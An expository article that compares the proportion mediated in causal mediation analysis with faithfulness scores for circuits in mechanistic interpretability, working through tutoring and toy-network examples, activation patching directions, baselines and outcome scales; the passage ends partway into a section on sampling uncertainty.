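# The proportion mediated and circuit faithfulness scores: what a percentage of an effect can show about mechanism

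## The two ratios and the terms they rest on

The proportion mediated is the share of a cause's effect on an outcome that passes through an intermediate variable. Sociologists were using it by the 1970s, and psychologists, epidemiologists and medical researchers report it today. A faithfulness score is a similar ratio from mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations that a neural network has learned. It is the share of a network's performance on a task that remains when researchers leave only a circuit, a small proposed part of the network, working normally. Researchers usually report both ratios as percentages.

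### Cause, mediator and outcome

Consider a pupil who may or may not have a tutor before an exam. A tutor can raise the mark in two ways: by explaining the material during lessons, and by getting the pupil to study more at home. The tutor is the cause, the mark is the outcome, and the hours of study at home are the mediator, a variable that the cause changes and that changes the outcome in its turn. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the pupil studies two hours a week without a tutor and six hours with one, and that the mark follows this rule, in which "tutor" equals 1 or 0:

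mark = 40 + 4 × tutor + 3 × hours + 1 × tutor × hours

The last term means an hour at home adds four marks for a pupil with a tutor and three for a pupil without one, perhaps because the tutor has pointed out what to practise. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one component depends on the value of another. The separate effects then do not add up to the total. The rule gives four possible marks.

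| | Two hours at home | Six hours at home |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 46 | 58 |
| Tutor | 52 | 68 |

Ordinarily, we would see only two of these marks, 46 for the pupil without a tutor and 68 for the pupil with one. To get 52, someone would have to hire the tutor but keep the pupil to the original two hours of study, and to get 58, make the pupil study six hours without a tutor.

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause switches and everything downstream responds, which is 68 − 46 = 22 marks. The natural direct effect is the change when the cause switches but the mediator stays at its old value, which is 52 − 46 = 6 marks. The indirect effect is the part that the mediator carries, and it has two versions. The pure indirect effect changes only the mediator and leaves the cause at its old value, giving 58 − 46 = 12 marks. The total indirect effect changes the mediator while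 the cause is at its new value, giving 68 − 52 = 16 marks. Despite its name, the total indirect effect is only part of the total effect. The 4-mark difference between the two versions is the interaction, since each of the four extra hours is worth one more mark with a tutor than without.

In symbols, write Y(x, M(x')) for the outcome when the cause has the value x and the mediator has whatever value it would take if the cause were x'. With E for the average over a population, the four effects are:

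- total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- pure indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- total indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect (6 + 16 = 22), because Y(1, M(0)) cancels when they are added. Using the pure indirect effect instead of the total indirect effect can give a different sum (6 + 12 = 18).

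The indirect effect was harder to define than the direct effect. To measure a direct effect, one can hold the mediator fixed and change the cause, but there is no variable one can hold fixed to block the direct route and leave only the indirect one. The computer scientist Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper dating from 2001, recalled that the indirect effect had therefore seemed to lack any operational meaning. His solution was to leave the cause unchanged and give the mediator the value it would have had under the other setting of the cause. He also showed that, when there is an interaction, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a switch minus the direct effect of the reverse switch. In the tutoring example, taking the tutor away while holding the pupil to six hours lowers the score by 10 marks, so the total effect is again 12 − (−10) = 22.

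The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined similar quantities in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, and Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural". The terms are still used inconsistently. Pearl's indirect effect is the pure one. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, an epidemiological study of whether smoking causes strokes by widening small veins, instead uses "natural indirect effect" for the total one, which is the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction. Readers therefore have to check which one "indirect effect" refers to.

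Pearl's paper uses "natural" in a more exact sense, in contrast to "controlled". A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps this patient only when taken with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because it holds aspirin at its pre-treatment level, which is none, and the drug doesn't help without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at some positive dose is not zero. The natural effect is relevant to whether the drug would still work if the manufacturer removed the side effect, and the controlled effect to what the drug does for people whose doctor has told them to take aspirin.

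Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Suppose a researcher wants to find the mark a pupil would get with a tutor if she studied for as many hours as she would have without one. The researcher needs to know both what she does with the tutor and what she would have done without. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, pointed out that this would mean testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely practical, so estimates rely on assumptions about what else influences the mediator and the outcome. Unlike a person, a neural network doesn't remember its earlier treatment, so researchers can run it on one prompt, record everything, and run it again on another.

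### The linear model and its ratio

Most published mediation analyses use a simpler model with no interaction. It has two equations, where X is the cause, M the mediator and Y the outcome:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c'X + bM + e₂

The terms i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything the model leaves out. The path a is the change in the mediator for each unit of the cause. The path b is the change in the outcome for each unit of the mediator, with the cause held fixed. The path c' is the direct effect. Putting the right-hand side of the equation for M in place of M in the equation for Y gives a coefficient on X of c' + ab, and this is the total effect, which textbooks write as c. The indirect effect is the product ab: the cause moves the mediator by a, and each unit of that movement is worth b. The proportion mediated follows at once:

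proportion mediated = ab / (ab + c') = 1 − c'/c

If the tutor's rule has no interaction term, then a is 4 (the extra hours), b is 3 and c' is 4. The indirect effect is 12 marks, the total effect is 16, and the proportion mediated is 75 percent. The pure and total indirect effects are equal because an hour at home adds three marks with or without a tutor. Pearl explains that, in general, reversing a change in a linear system only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

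The usual source for the proportion mediated is *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis* (1975) by the sociologists Alwin and Hauser, who claimed no originality and credited a 1972 book by Otis Dudley Duncan, David Featherman and Beverly Duncan. Their procedure uses two ordinary regressions, one of the outcome on the cause and one that adds the mediator. The proportion mediated is the fall in the coefficient on the cause from the first regression to the second, divided by the coefficient in the first.

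Alwin and Hauser illustrated it with American data from March 1962 on non-black men aged 35 to 44 who did not come from farms. The cause was the father's occupational status and the outcome was the son's income. The total effect, in standardised units, was 0.1746. Of this, 0.0843 (48 percent) passed through the son's education, 0.0411 (24 percent) passed through the status of his job but not his education, and 0.0492 (28 percent) passed through neither. The 48 percent consisted of 19 percent of the total effect that ran from education directly to income and 29 percent that ran from education to a better job and then to income.

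The ratio is appealing partly because it has no units, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't change it. Alwin and Hauser proved that standardising the variables doesn't change it either. Researchers can therefore sometimes compare the ratio between two populations even when the surveys measured income or status on different scales. The ratio also seems to answer a question people ask, which Alwin and Hauser phrased as "How much does mechanism Z contribute to the effect of X on Y?" Readers outside the field can understand "almost half" more easily than a coefficient of 0.0843. Nearly fifty years later, in a description of *manymome*, a software package that computes such effects, Cheung and Cheung (2023) still traced the measure to Alwin and Hauser and called it easy to interpret when all the effects have the same sign.

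That condition matters because the direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which promotes clots, so its indirect effect lowers the risk of clots while its direct effect raises it. This is called inconsistent mediation, or suppression, and it can make the ratio negative or greater than one.

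Alwin and Hauser also cautioned about the word "direct." An effect is direct only relative to the mediators in the model, and an unmeasured variable may carry part or all of it. The 28 percent in their example is therefore the share that two named variables did not carry. All of it could run through something else, such as an inheritance or a father's acquaintances.

### Interventions on a language model

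A language model takes a text, the prompt, and gives a raw score, or logit, to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the model makes that token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each position separately. Every component reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The model computes its logits from the sum after the last layer. Because each output is added to the stream, it is available to every later component, so we can draw the network as a graph in which each component is a node with an edge to every component after it. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a particular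 prompt.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the natural next word is "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general prediction that a name comes next, cancels out. The logit difference also gives the odds between the two names, so a difference of 2 means that the model makes "Mary" about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as "John".

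To see what a component contributes, researchers compare two runs of the network. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a matched prompt that changes the information the task needs. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the corrupted prompt keeps the same sentence frame but uses three different names, with Gary and Nora going to the store and Naomi buying the flowers. Because no name repeats, the prompt doesn't indicate which one is the answer.

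Researchers then change the activations. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation with something that should not carry the information in question: zeros, the component's average over many prompts, or its value from another prompt (resampling). Zeros remove the component's entire output. Miller and colleagues explain that an average or a resampled value removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, so a head that always signals "a name comes next" continues to do so. In restoring, researchers run the network on the corrupted prompt and insert a component's activation from the clean run to see how much of the right behaviour comes back.

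The terms of mediation analysis carry over to circuits fairly easily. The cause is the prompt, which switches from corrupted to clean; the mediator is a component's activation; and the outcome is the logit difference. Interpretability researchers borrowed these terms deliberately. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a line of interpretability research, called causal mediation analysis, that treats a network's components as mediators.

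A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections proposed to carry out the task. The rest of the network is its complement. There are four ways to test a circuit, because an intervention can go in either of two directions and can target either the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues lay them out as follows.

| Prompt | Intervention | What should happen if the circuit is right |
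|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The model can no longer do the task |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model does the task again |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | The model goes on doing the task |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The model still cannot do the task |

The tests in the two middle rows both measure how close the altered network comes to the intact one, but they differ in which connections can carry information from the clean prompt. If a researcher ablates every connection in the complement, that information can reach the output only along the circuit's own connections. If the researcher instead restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, their clean activations also travel along connections outside the circuit.

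### Two formulas for faithfulness

Let m stand for the score on the task, for instance the average logit difference over a set of prompts. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, meaning the network with its complement ablated. The plain version of the faithfulness score is

faithfulness = m(C) / m(M)

Miller and colleagues multiply this ratio by 100 and call it the percentage of the logit difference recovered. At 100 percent, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by the same amount with only the circuit intact as it does in the whole network.

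Many papers subtract a baseline from both scores before dividing. Hsu and colleagues write

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(empty)] / [m(M) − m(empty)]

where m(empty) is the score of the network with nothing of the circuit left intact. In their experiments this means a network with every attention head ablated. The MLPs stay in place, since their circuits consist of heads only, so "empty" does not mean that the whole network is gone. The point of the subtraction is to deny the circuit credit for whatever the stripped network would have scored anyway. A circuit with nothing in it now scores exactly 0 and the full model exactly 1, whereas under the plain formula an empty circuit scores m(empty)/m(M), which may be some way from zero.

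The same circuit can get different corrected scores depending on the baseline, which is the stripped network's logit difference. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has one of 2, so the plain score is 50 percent. If the stripped network still has a logit difference of 1, the baseline-corrected score is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 33 percent. If the stripped network gives both names equal logits, the baseline is zero and the two formulas agree. Ablation can also use activations from prompts in which "John" would have been the right answer. The stripped network's logit for "John" may then exceed its logit for "Mary" by 4, which makes the baseline −4 and the corrected score (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 percent.

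Hsu and colleagues aim for a score of 1 with as few components as possible. A circuit should reproduce what the full model does, including its weaknesses, so a circuit that does the task better or worse than the model has failed to reproduce it.

The corrected formula, like the proportion mediated, divides the change that comes about through selected parts by the change that comes about when everything responds. Under some choices of ablation and baseline, the two are the same quantity. People also interpret them in the same way. Alwin and Hauser concluded from their 48 percent that almost half of the effect of a father's status on his son's income was due to the son's educational advantage, and Hsu and colleagues define faithfulness as the proportion of the model's performance that a circuit explains. Both ratios are calculated only from outcomes under different settings of the parts, whereas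 a mechanism consists of which parts do what, and in what order. It is therefore not obvious that the percentage measures how much of the mechanism researchers have found, or that the remainder measures how much is still missing, although it is easy to read them that way.

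## A two-component network whose one effect has several proportions

The smallest network in which a circuit can leave something out has two components, A and B. Suppose each has an activation of 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and that the network's score, say its logit difference, follows this rule:

y = k + pA + qB + rAB

Here k is the score on the corrupted prompt, p is what A adds alone, q is what B adds alone, and r is the interaction, which appears only when both are on. The proposed circuit is A, so B is the complement. For now, neither component receives the other's output, so a researcher can turn each one on or off separately and get four scores.

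| | B at its corrupted value | B at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| A at its corrupted value | k | k + q |
| A at its clean value | k + p | k + p + q + r |

The total effect of switching the prompt from corrupted to clean is p + q + r. We can calculate A's share in at least two reasonable ways.

### Restoring against ablating

Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the score from k to k + p, which recovers p/(p + q + r) of the total effect. Ablating A in the clean run, by replacing its value with the one from the corrupted run, lowers the score from k + p + q + r to k + q, which removes (p + r)/(p + q + r) of the total effect. The numerators, p and p + r, differ by r. They correspond to the pure and total indirect effects in the tutoring example, with the prompt as the cause, A as the mediator and B as the direct route.

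Three networks with the same total effect of 4 show how much this can matter.

| Network | p, q, r | Restoring A recovers | Ablating A removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3, 1, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| AND-like | 0, 0, 4 | 0% | 100% |
| OR-like | 4, 4, −4 | 100% | 0% |

In the AND-like network, the score rises only if both components are on. Restoring A recovers 0 percent of the effect because B is still off, and ablating A removes 100 percent. In the OR-like network, either component is enough, so restoring A recovers 100 percent of the effect, and ablating A removes 0 percent because B is still on. B gets the same percentages as A in both networks, so the two components' shares add up to either 0 or 200 percent, depending on the experiment.

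Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) work through the same two gates in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They call restoring "denoising" and ablating with corrupted activations "noising". Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, ablating it tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour, and neither result implies the other. They consider it an underrated point that the two directions are not symmetric. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score a language model's answers, calls denoising "the symmetric choice". This fairly describes the procedure, which only swaps the two runs, and the documentation also lists one direction as measuring necessity and the other sufficiency. But the library divides each effect by the original difference between the two runs, so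 a reader who sees "0.75" needs to know which direction produced it.

Real networks contain both patterns. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that restoring a component measures its pure indirect effect and that ablating it measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. They measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". One head, in the tenth of the model's twelve layers, copies the right name to the output. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, while ablating it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranked first of the 144 when they were restored and twelfth when they were ablated. Heads that detect a repeated name showed the reverse pattern, with almost no effect when restored and a clear one when ablated.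 The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so the restored heads' output had no repetition to act on.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that inferring the gate from the sign of the interaction (positive for AND, negative for OR) can give the wrong answer. Four "backup" heads, which earlier researchers had described as behaving like the name-copying heads, all had negative interactions, as expected of backups. But for three of the four, ablating the main name-copying heads hardly changed the effect of ablating the backup, so these three were interacting mainly with something else. A single component's interaction is measured against the whole of the rest of the network, and one number cannot identify which part is responsible.

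The gap between the two readings also depends on how different the prompts are. If the prompt change moves A and B only half as far, their separate effects halve, but the interaction falls to a quarter because it is a product. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small once by restoring and once by ablating, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose two prompts differ by one singular or plural word. For the names task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. So two researchers studying the same task in the same model can disagree about whether restoring and ablating are interchangeable because they chose different corrupted prompts.

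Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement to classify connections. They search for a circuit twice, once by ablating and once by restoring. They assign connections to AND gates if only the ablating search finds them, to OR gates if only the restoring search does, and to ADDER gates, where contributions sum, if both do. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the damage. Removing one connection did little damage for OR gates. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. The two searches need to return about the same number of connections, or some additive connections will be classed as AND or OR.

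Their analysis implies that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every connection of an AND gate but only one connection of each OR gate. In the OR-like network above, A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and so is B alone. A method that favors small circuits will keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues concede that their more complete circuits were not significantly more faithful than the ordinary ones, so a researcher looking only at faithfulness would have no reason to prefer them.

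### When one component takes the other's output as input

So far, A and B have worked in parallel. Suppose again that p = 3, q = 1 and r = 0, but that B now comes after A in the network and copies its value. If a researcher restores A in the corrupted run and lets B recompute, B switches on too and the score rises by 4, which is 100 percent of the total effect. If the researcher restores A but holds B at its corrupted value, the score rises by 3, which is 75 percent.

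Both percentages are correct, but the first counts A's total effect and the second counts only its direct effect on the output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates the two by measuring a patched component's direct effect and subtracting it from the total effect. The remainder, here 1 out of 4, is the effect that travels through later layers. The total alone doesn't show whether a component acts on the output directly or passes information to others that do. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that ordinary patching gives the same result whether A acts on the output only through B or acts directly while B merely adjusts the strength of the signal. Researchers have to patch individual paths between components to distinguish these cases.

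The shares can now add up to more than 100 percent even without an interaction. A carries 100 percent of the effect and B carries 25 percent, because the route from A through B counts towards both. Alwin and Hauser's income data have the same overlap, since the 29 percent that ran through both the son's education and his job counts towards the share of each.

The proposed circuit, A, does worse in the opposite arrangement, where A copies B. Restoring A in the corrupted run still recovers 75 percent of the effect. But ablating B in the clean run now switches A off too, so none of the effect remains and A scores 0 percent on that test.

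Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the reason with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer, because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. Ablating finds the head, the neuron and the input words. Since a restored activation carries the effects of every earlier step in the clean run, a circuit can get a high score from restoring even if it omits all of those steps.

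### The proof that the two ratios can be the same

The baseline-corrected faithfulness score can be the same quantity as a ratio from mediation analysis, provided the mediator is the circuit's complement rather than the circuit itself.

Let D be all the components outside the circuit. As before, 1 is the clean prompt and 0 is the corrupted one. Let Y(x, D(x')) be the logit difference, always for the same pair of answers, when the network runs on prompt x but the activations in D come from prompt x'. If researchers ablate by resampling from the corrupted run, each of the three terms in the formula can be written in this notation.

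1. The full model's score is m(M) = E[Y(1, D(1))], because setting the complement to the activations it would have had anyway changes nothing.
2. The circuit's score is m(C) = E[Y(1, D(0))]. The prompt is clean, the complement has its corrupted activations, and everything else responds.
3. If the baseline takes every activation from the corrupted run, it reproduces that run, so m(empty) = E[Y(0, D(0))].

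Substituting these into the formula gives

faithfulness = E[Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))] / E[Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))]

The numerator is the natural direct effect with respect to the complement, and the denominator is the total effect. Since the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect sum to the total effect, it follows that

faithfulness = 1 − (total indirect effect through the complement / total effect)

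The baseline-corrected faithfulness score is therefore one minus the proportion mediated by everything the researchers left out of the circuit. In the side-by-side network, the total indirect effect through B is q + r, and 1 − (q + r)/(p + q + r) equals p/(p + q + r), the proportion that restoring A recovers. When one component receives the other's output, the equality with restoring no longer holds, as the last two examples showed, but the equality with the natural direct effect does.

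The proof also shows that the whole interaction counts toward the complement's share. In the AND-like network, the circuits {A} and {B} each score 0 percent, although together they score 100 percent. A low score therefore does not mean that the circuit contributes little, and 100 minus the score does not measure what the complement could do without the circuit.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues identify the gap between the full model and the circuit, before any division, as the complement's indirect effect (they call it "natural", meaning the total version). Dividing by the total effect turns their identity into the one above. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) had already used a score of this form, called the proportion explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average unexplained effect to the average total effect. The paper measures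 each effect as a distance between two outputs, so overshooting the full model lowers a circuit's score.

The toy rule can be filled in with measurements from GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the 26 heads that earlier researchers had proposed as the circuit for the names task. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, and ablating only the circuit lowered it by 4.75. With the all-heads ablation as the baseline, the circuit's faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68, or 61 percent, but ablating the circuit removes 4.75/3.68, or 129 percent, of the all-heads effect. Solving for the terms of the toy rule gives p ≈ 2.2, r ≈ 2.5 and q ≈ −1.1. The value of q is negative because the outside heads hurt performance when the circuit is off.

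### Where the correspondence fails

The GPT-2 calculation does not fully meet the conditions of the proof. The third step requires the baseline to be the corrupted run, but this calculation ablates only the heads, so the MLPs still recompute and the clean prompt's words still enter the residual stream. The denominator is therefore the part of the total effect that depends on the heads. The score that Hsu and colleagues use has the same feature. This denominator is usable, but the percentages are shares of a quantity that can be smaller or larger than the total effect.

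Leaving out the baseline distorts the proportion more. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives a score of k = 6 in the additive network with p = 3 and q = 1. The circuit then scores 9 and the full model 10, so the plain ratio is 90 percent, compared with 75 percent when the baseline is subtracted. An empty circuit gets 60 percent. Changing k does not affect what A or B does, but the circuit would get 99 percent with k = 96 and 50 percent with k = −2.

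The second step fails when researchers ablate with averages or zeros. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces an average activation, so the experiment has no pure indirect effect or interaction to measure. In the AND-like network with k = 0, averaging over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts gives an ablated component the value 0.5. The circuit then scores 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2, the stripped network scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and the full model scores 4. The faithfulness score is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 33 percent, compared with 0 under resampling.

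Zeroing a component creates another problem because it also removes the part of its output that is the same on every prompt. Suppose that in the additive network B's activation is 4 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on the clean one, instead of 0 and 1, and that k is 4 lower to compensate. The network's scores on both prompts stay the same. But zeroing B now removes 5 points on the clean prompt instead of 1, and the circuit's corrected score drops from 75 percent to 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

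The correspondence also fails for circuits made of connections, but for a different reason. In the network where B copies A, a circuit that includes the route from A through B to the output but excludes the direct connection from A to the output scores 25 percent. No selection of whole components can give this result, because leaving A intact sends its clean activation down both routes. The proof assumed that every component has one value at a time, but here B receives A's clean value while the output receives A's corrupted value through the direct connection.

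Treating paths as the mediators solves this problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy components so that every path from input to output has its own copy of each component on it, then feed the clean prompt to the paths in the hypothesis and the corrupted prompt to the rest. They show that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, which is the effect that travels only along chosen paths. The earlier proof still holds, with "paths outside the circuit" in place of "components outside the circuit". The path-specific effect is much harder to obtain in people, because one cannot make a second copy of a pupil's study hours and show one copy to the tutor and the other to the examiner.

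### The proportion eliminated and the four-way decomposition

Ablating with a fixed average or with zeros has a closer relative in mediation analysis than the natural direct effect. It is the controlled direct effect of Pearl's aspirin example. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it to define a different ratio, the proportion eliminated:

proportion eliminated = (total effect − controlled direct effect) / total effect

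This is the share of the effect that would disappear if someone held the mediator at one chosen value for the whole population. It suits policy questions, such as how much of an exposure's harm would remain if a health service brought everyone's blood pressure to the same level.

In the tutoring example, the total effect was 22 marks, and a tutor adds 4 marks plus one for every hour of study. If a school allowed no study at home, a tutor would add 4 marks, and the proportion eliminated would be 18/22, or 82 percent. It would be 73 percent if everyone studied for two hours and 55 percent if everyone studied for six.

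VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which he published in 2014, shows where the differences come from. It splits the total effect into four parts, once the researcher has chosen a reference value for the mediator. With zero hours as the reference, the parts in the tutoring example are:

- the controlled direct effect, which is what the tutor adds with no study at all: 4 marks
- the reference interaction, which is the extra the tutor gets out of the two hours the pupil would have studied anyway: 2 marks
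- the mediated interaction, which is the extra the tutor gets out of the four additional hours: 4 marks
- the pure indirect effect, which is what the four additional hours add without a tutor: 12 marks

The first two sum to the natural direct effect of 6 marks, and the last two to the total indirect effect of 16. The proportion eliminated counts the last three. It is larger than the proportion mediated here because it also includes the 2 marks of reference interaction, which do not depend on the tutor changing the hours of study.

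When researchers resample from the corrupted run, the reference value and the old value of the mediator are the same, so the reference interaction is zero. That leaves three parts, which in the toy network with A as the mediator are q, r and p. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this three-way split, which is also VanderWeele's. If the reference value is an average or zero instead, the reference interaction is generally not zero, and the effect has four parts.

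Researchers could use an average-ablated circuit to compute one minus the proportion eliminated, but not with the usual formula. They would have to hold the complement at its average, run the circuit on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and divide the difference between the two outputs by the ordinary total effect. For the AND-like network this gives (2 − 0)/4, or 50 percent, while the usual formula gives 33 percent and resampling gives 0 percent.

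### The scale of the outcome

All the percentages so far were calculated with the logit difference as the outcome, but probability seems just as natural. Suppose the additive network, with k = 0, has only two possible answers. The logit difference is 0 on the corrupted prompt, 3 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 4 with both, so the probabilities of the right answer are 50, 95.3, 73.1 and 98.2 percent.

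| | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring A recovers | 75% | 94% |
| Ablating A removes | 75% | 52% |

Restoring A raises the probability by 45.3 of a possible 48.2 points, because little room remains above 95 percent. For the same reason, B compensates for much of A's effect when A is removed. A network with no interaction in its logits has a large negative interaction in its probabilities, and looks partly like an OR gate.

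A yes-or-no outcome exaggerates this. Suppose the outcome is whether the right answer has the higher logit. The network adds the effects of A and B in the same way whatever the value of k, but k determines which of them are enough to change the outcome. When k is −3.5, A alone and B alone both leave the logit difference below zero, and the two together bring it to 0.5, so the network behaves as an AND gate. When k is −0.5, either one is enough, so it behaves as an OR gate. When k is −2, A is enough and B is not, so A gets 100 percent by both tests and B gets 0 percent.

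Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because, they argue, it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to it, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This is a good reason to choose the scale on which contributions come closest to adding up, though the final normalisation step makes even this scale only approximately additive.

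The logit difference also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages the model will push the logits of the two answers towards equality. If the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, damage that makes the logits equal counts as recovering half of the effect. They suggest checking the two logits separately.

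The same weakness is more severe when the effect is measured by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when the corrupted prompt produces a very high loss, even a poor hypothesis will seem to explain nearly everything. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the logit difference is −8 on the corrupted prompt, 4 on the clean prompt and 0 with only the circuit intact. The circuit alone gives each answer a probability of one half, but the losses are about 8.00, 0.02 and 0.69, so it explains 92 percent of the difference in loss between the two prompts. They propose using the loss of a uniform guess as the starting point instead, and on that scale this circuit explains nothing.

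### Making the effects add up

Much of the trouble comes from r, and two papers from 2026 try to remove it, one by redefining the effects and the other by changing the network.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, start from a pure interaction, as in the AND-like network. The treatment is smoking, the mediator is blood pressure, and the outcome is the product of the two. When smoking goes from 0 to 1, the natural direct effect is zero, so the whole effect seems to run through blood pressure. When smoking goes from 1 back to 0, the natural direct effect is the whole effect, so none of it seems to run through blood pressure. Splitting a change into steps can also give odd results. In another of their examples, the effect is entirely direct in the first step and entirely indirect in the second, but entirely indirect when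 the same change is made in one step.

For continuous treatments, they divide the change in treatment into infinitely small steps. At each step they measure how much the treatment changes the outcome directly and how much it does so through the mediator, then add up the direct and indirect parts separately. The two totals sum to the total effect, change sign when the treatment change is reversed, and stay consistent if the interval is split. By these definitions, the effect in the smoking example is half direct and half indirect.

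In the toy network, this would mean increasing A and B together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, increasing A alone raises the score at a rate of p + rt, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives A a contribution of p + r/2. This is halfway between what restoring A recovers and what ablating it removes. A's share is still 75 percent in the additive network, and it is 50 percent in both the AND-like and OR-like networks.

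The shares of A and B now always sum to 100 percent, but they can hide differences in mechanism. A and B each get 50 percent in an AND gate, an OR gate and a network with p = 2, q = 2 and r = 0, although restoring and ablating together tell the three apart. Computing the shares would also require a researcher to blend activations artificially, because no prompt lies halfway between one with "Mary" and one with "Nora". Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic, since a large value is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components.

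The other approach is to train a network to have little interaction. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, take an existing network, such as one that steers an aircraft in a simulator, and attach a new final part that works with concepts people can name, such as "climb" and "dive". During training, they switch on each concept alone, starting with all concepts off, and penalise the squared difference between the sum of these separate effects and the effect of switching on all the concepts together. For a network with only A and B, that penalty is r². If training succeeds, restoring and ablating agree for every concept when measured from the all-off state, and each concept's percentage has a clear meaning. However, these percentages describe the part they trained to be additive, not the original network's route from input to action.

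## Simulation studies of the proportion mediated in psychology and epidemiology

The examples so far mostly treated each effect as known. In a study of people, researchers have to estimate the indirect and total effects from a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different estimates. The proportion mediated is the estimated indirect effect divided by the estimated total effect, and it can be much less reliable than either estimate.

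### Dividing by an uncertain total effect

Suppose the true indirect effect is 1 and the true total effect is 2, so the true proportion mediated is 50 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that researchers know the indirect effect exactly, and only their estimate of the total effect varies from sample to sample. The standard error of that estimate, or the typical size of this variation, is 0.2 in a large study and 1 in a study with one twenty-fifth as many participants. About 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true total effect.

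| | Large study | Small study |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 95% of estimated total effects | 1.61 to 2.39 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| Proportions these give | 42% to 62% | 25% to 2,500% |
| Symmetric interval around 50% | 40% to 60% | 1% to 99% |

The small study's proportions are lopsided because the total effect is in the denominator. An estimate of the total effect that is 1.96 too high halves the proportion, while one that is 1.96 too low multiplies it by 50. About one small study in 44 would get a negative total effect and therefore a negative proportion.

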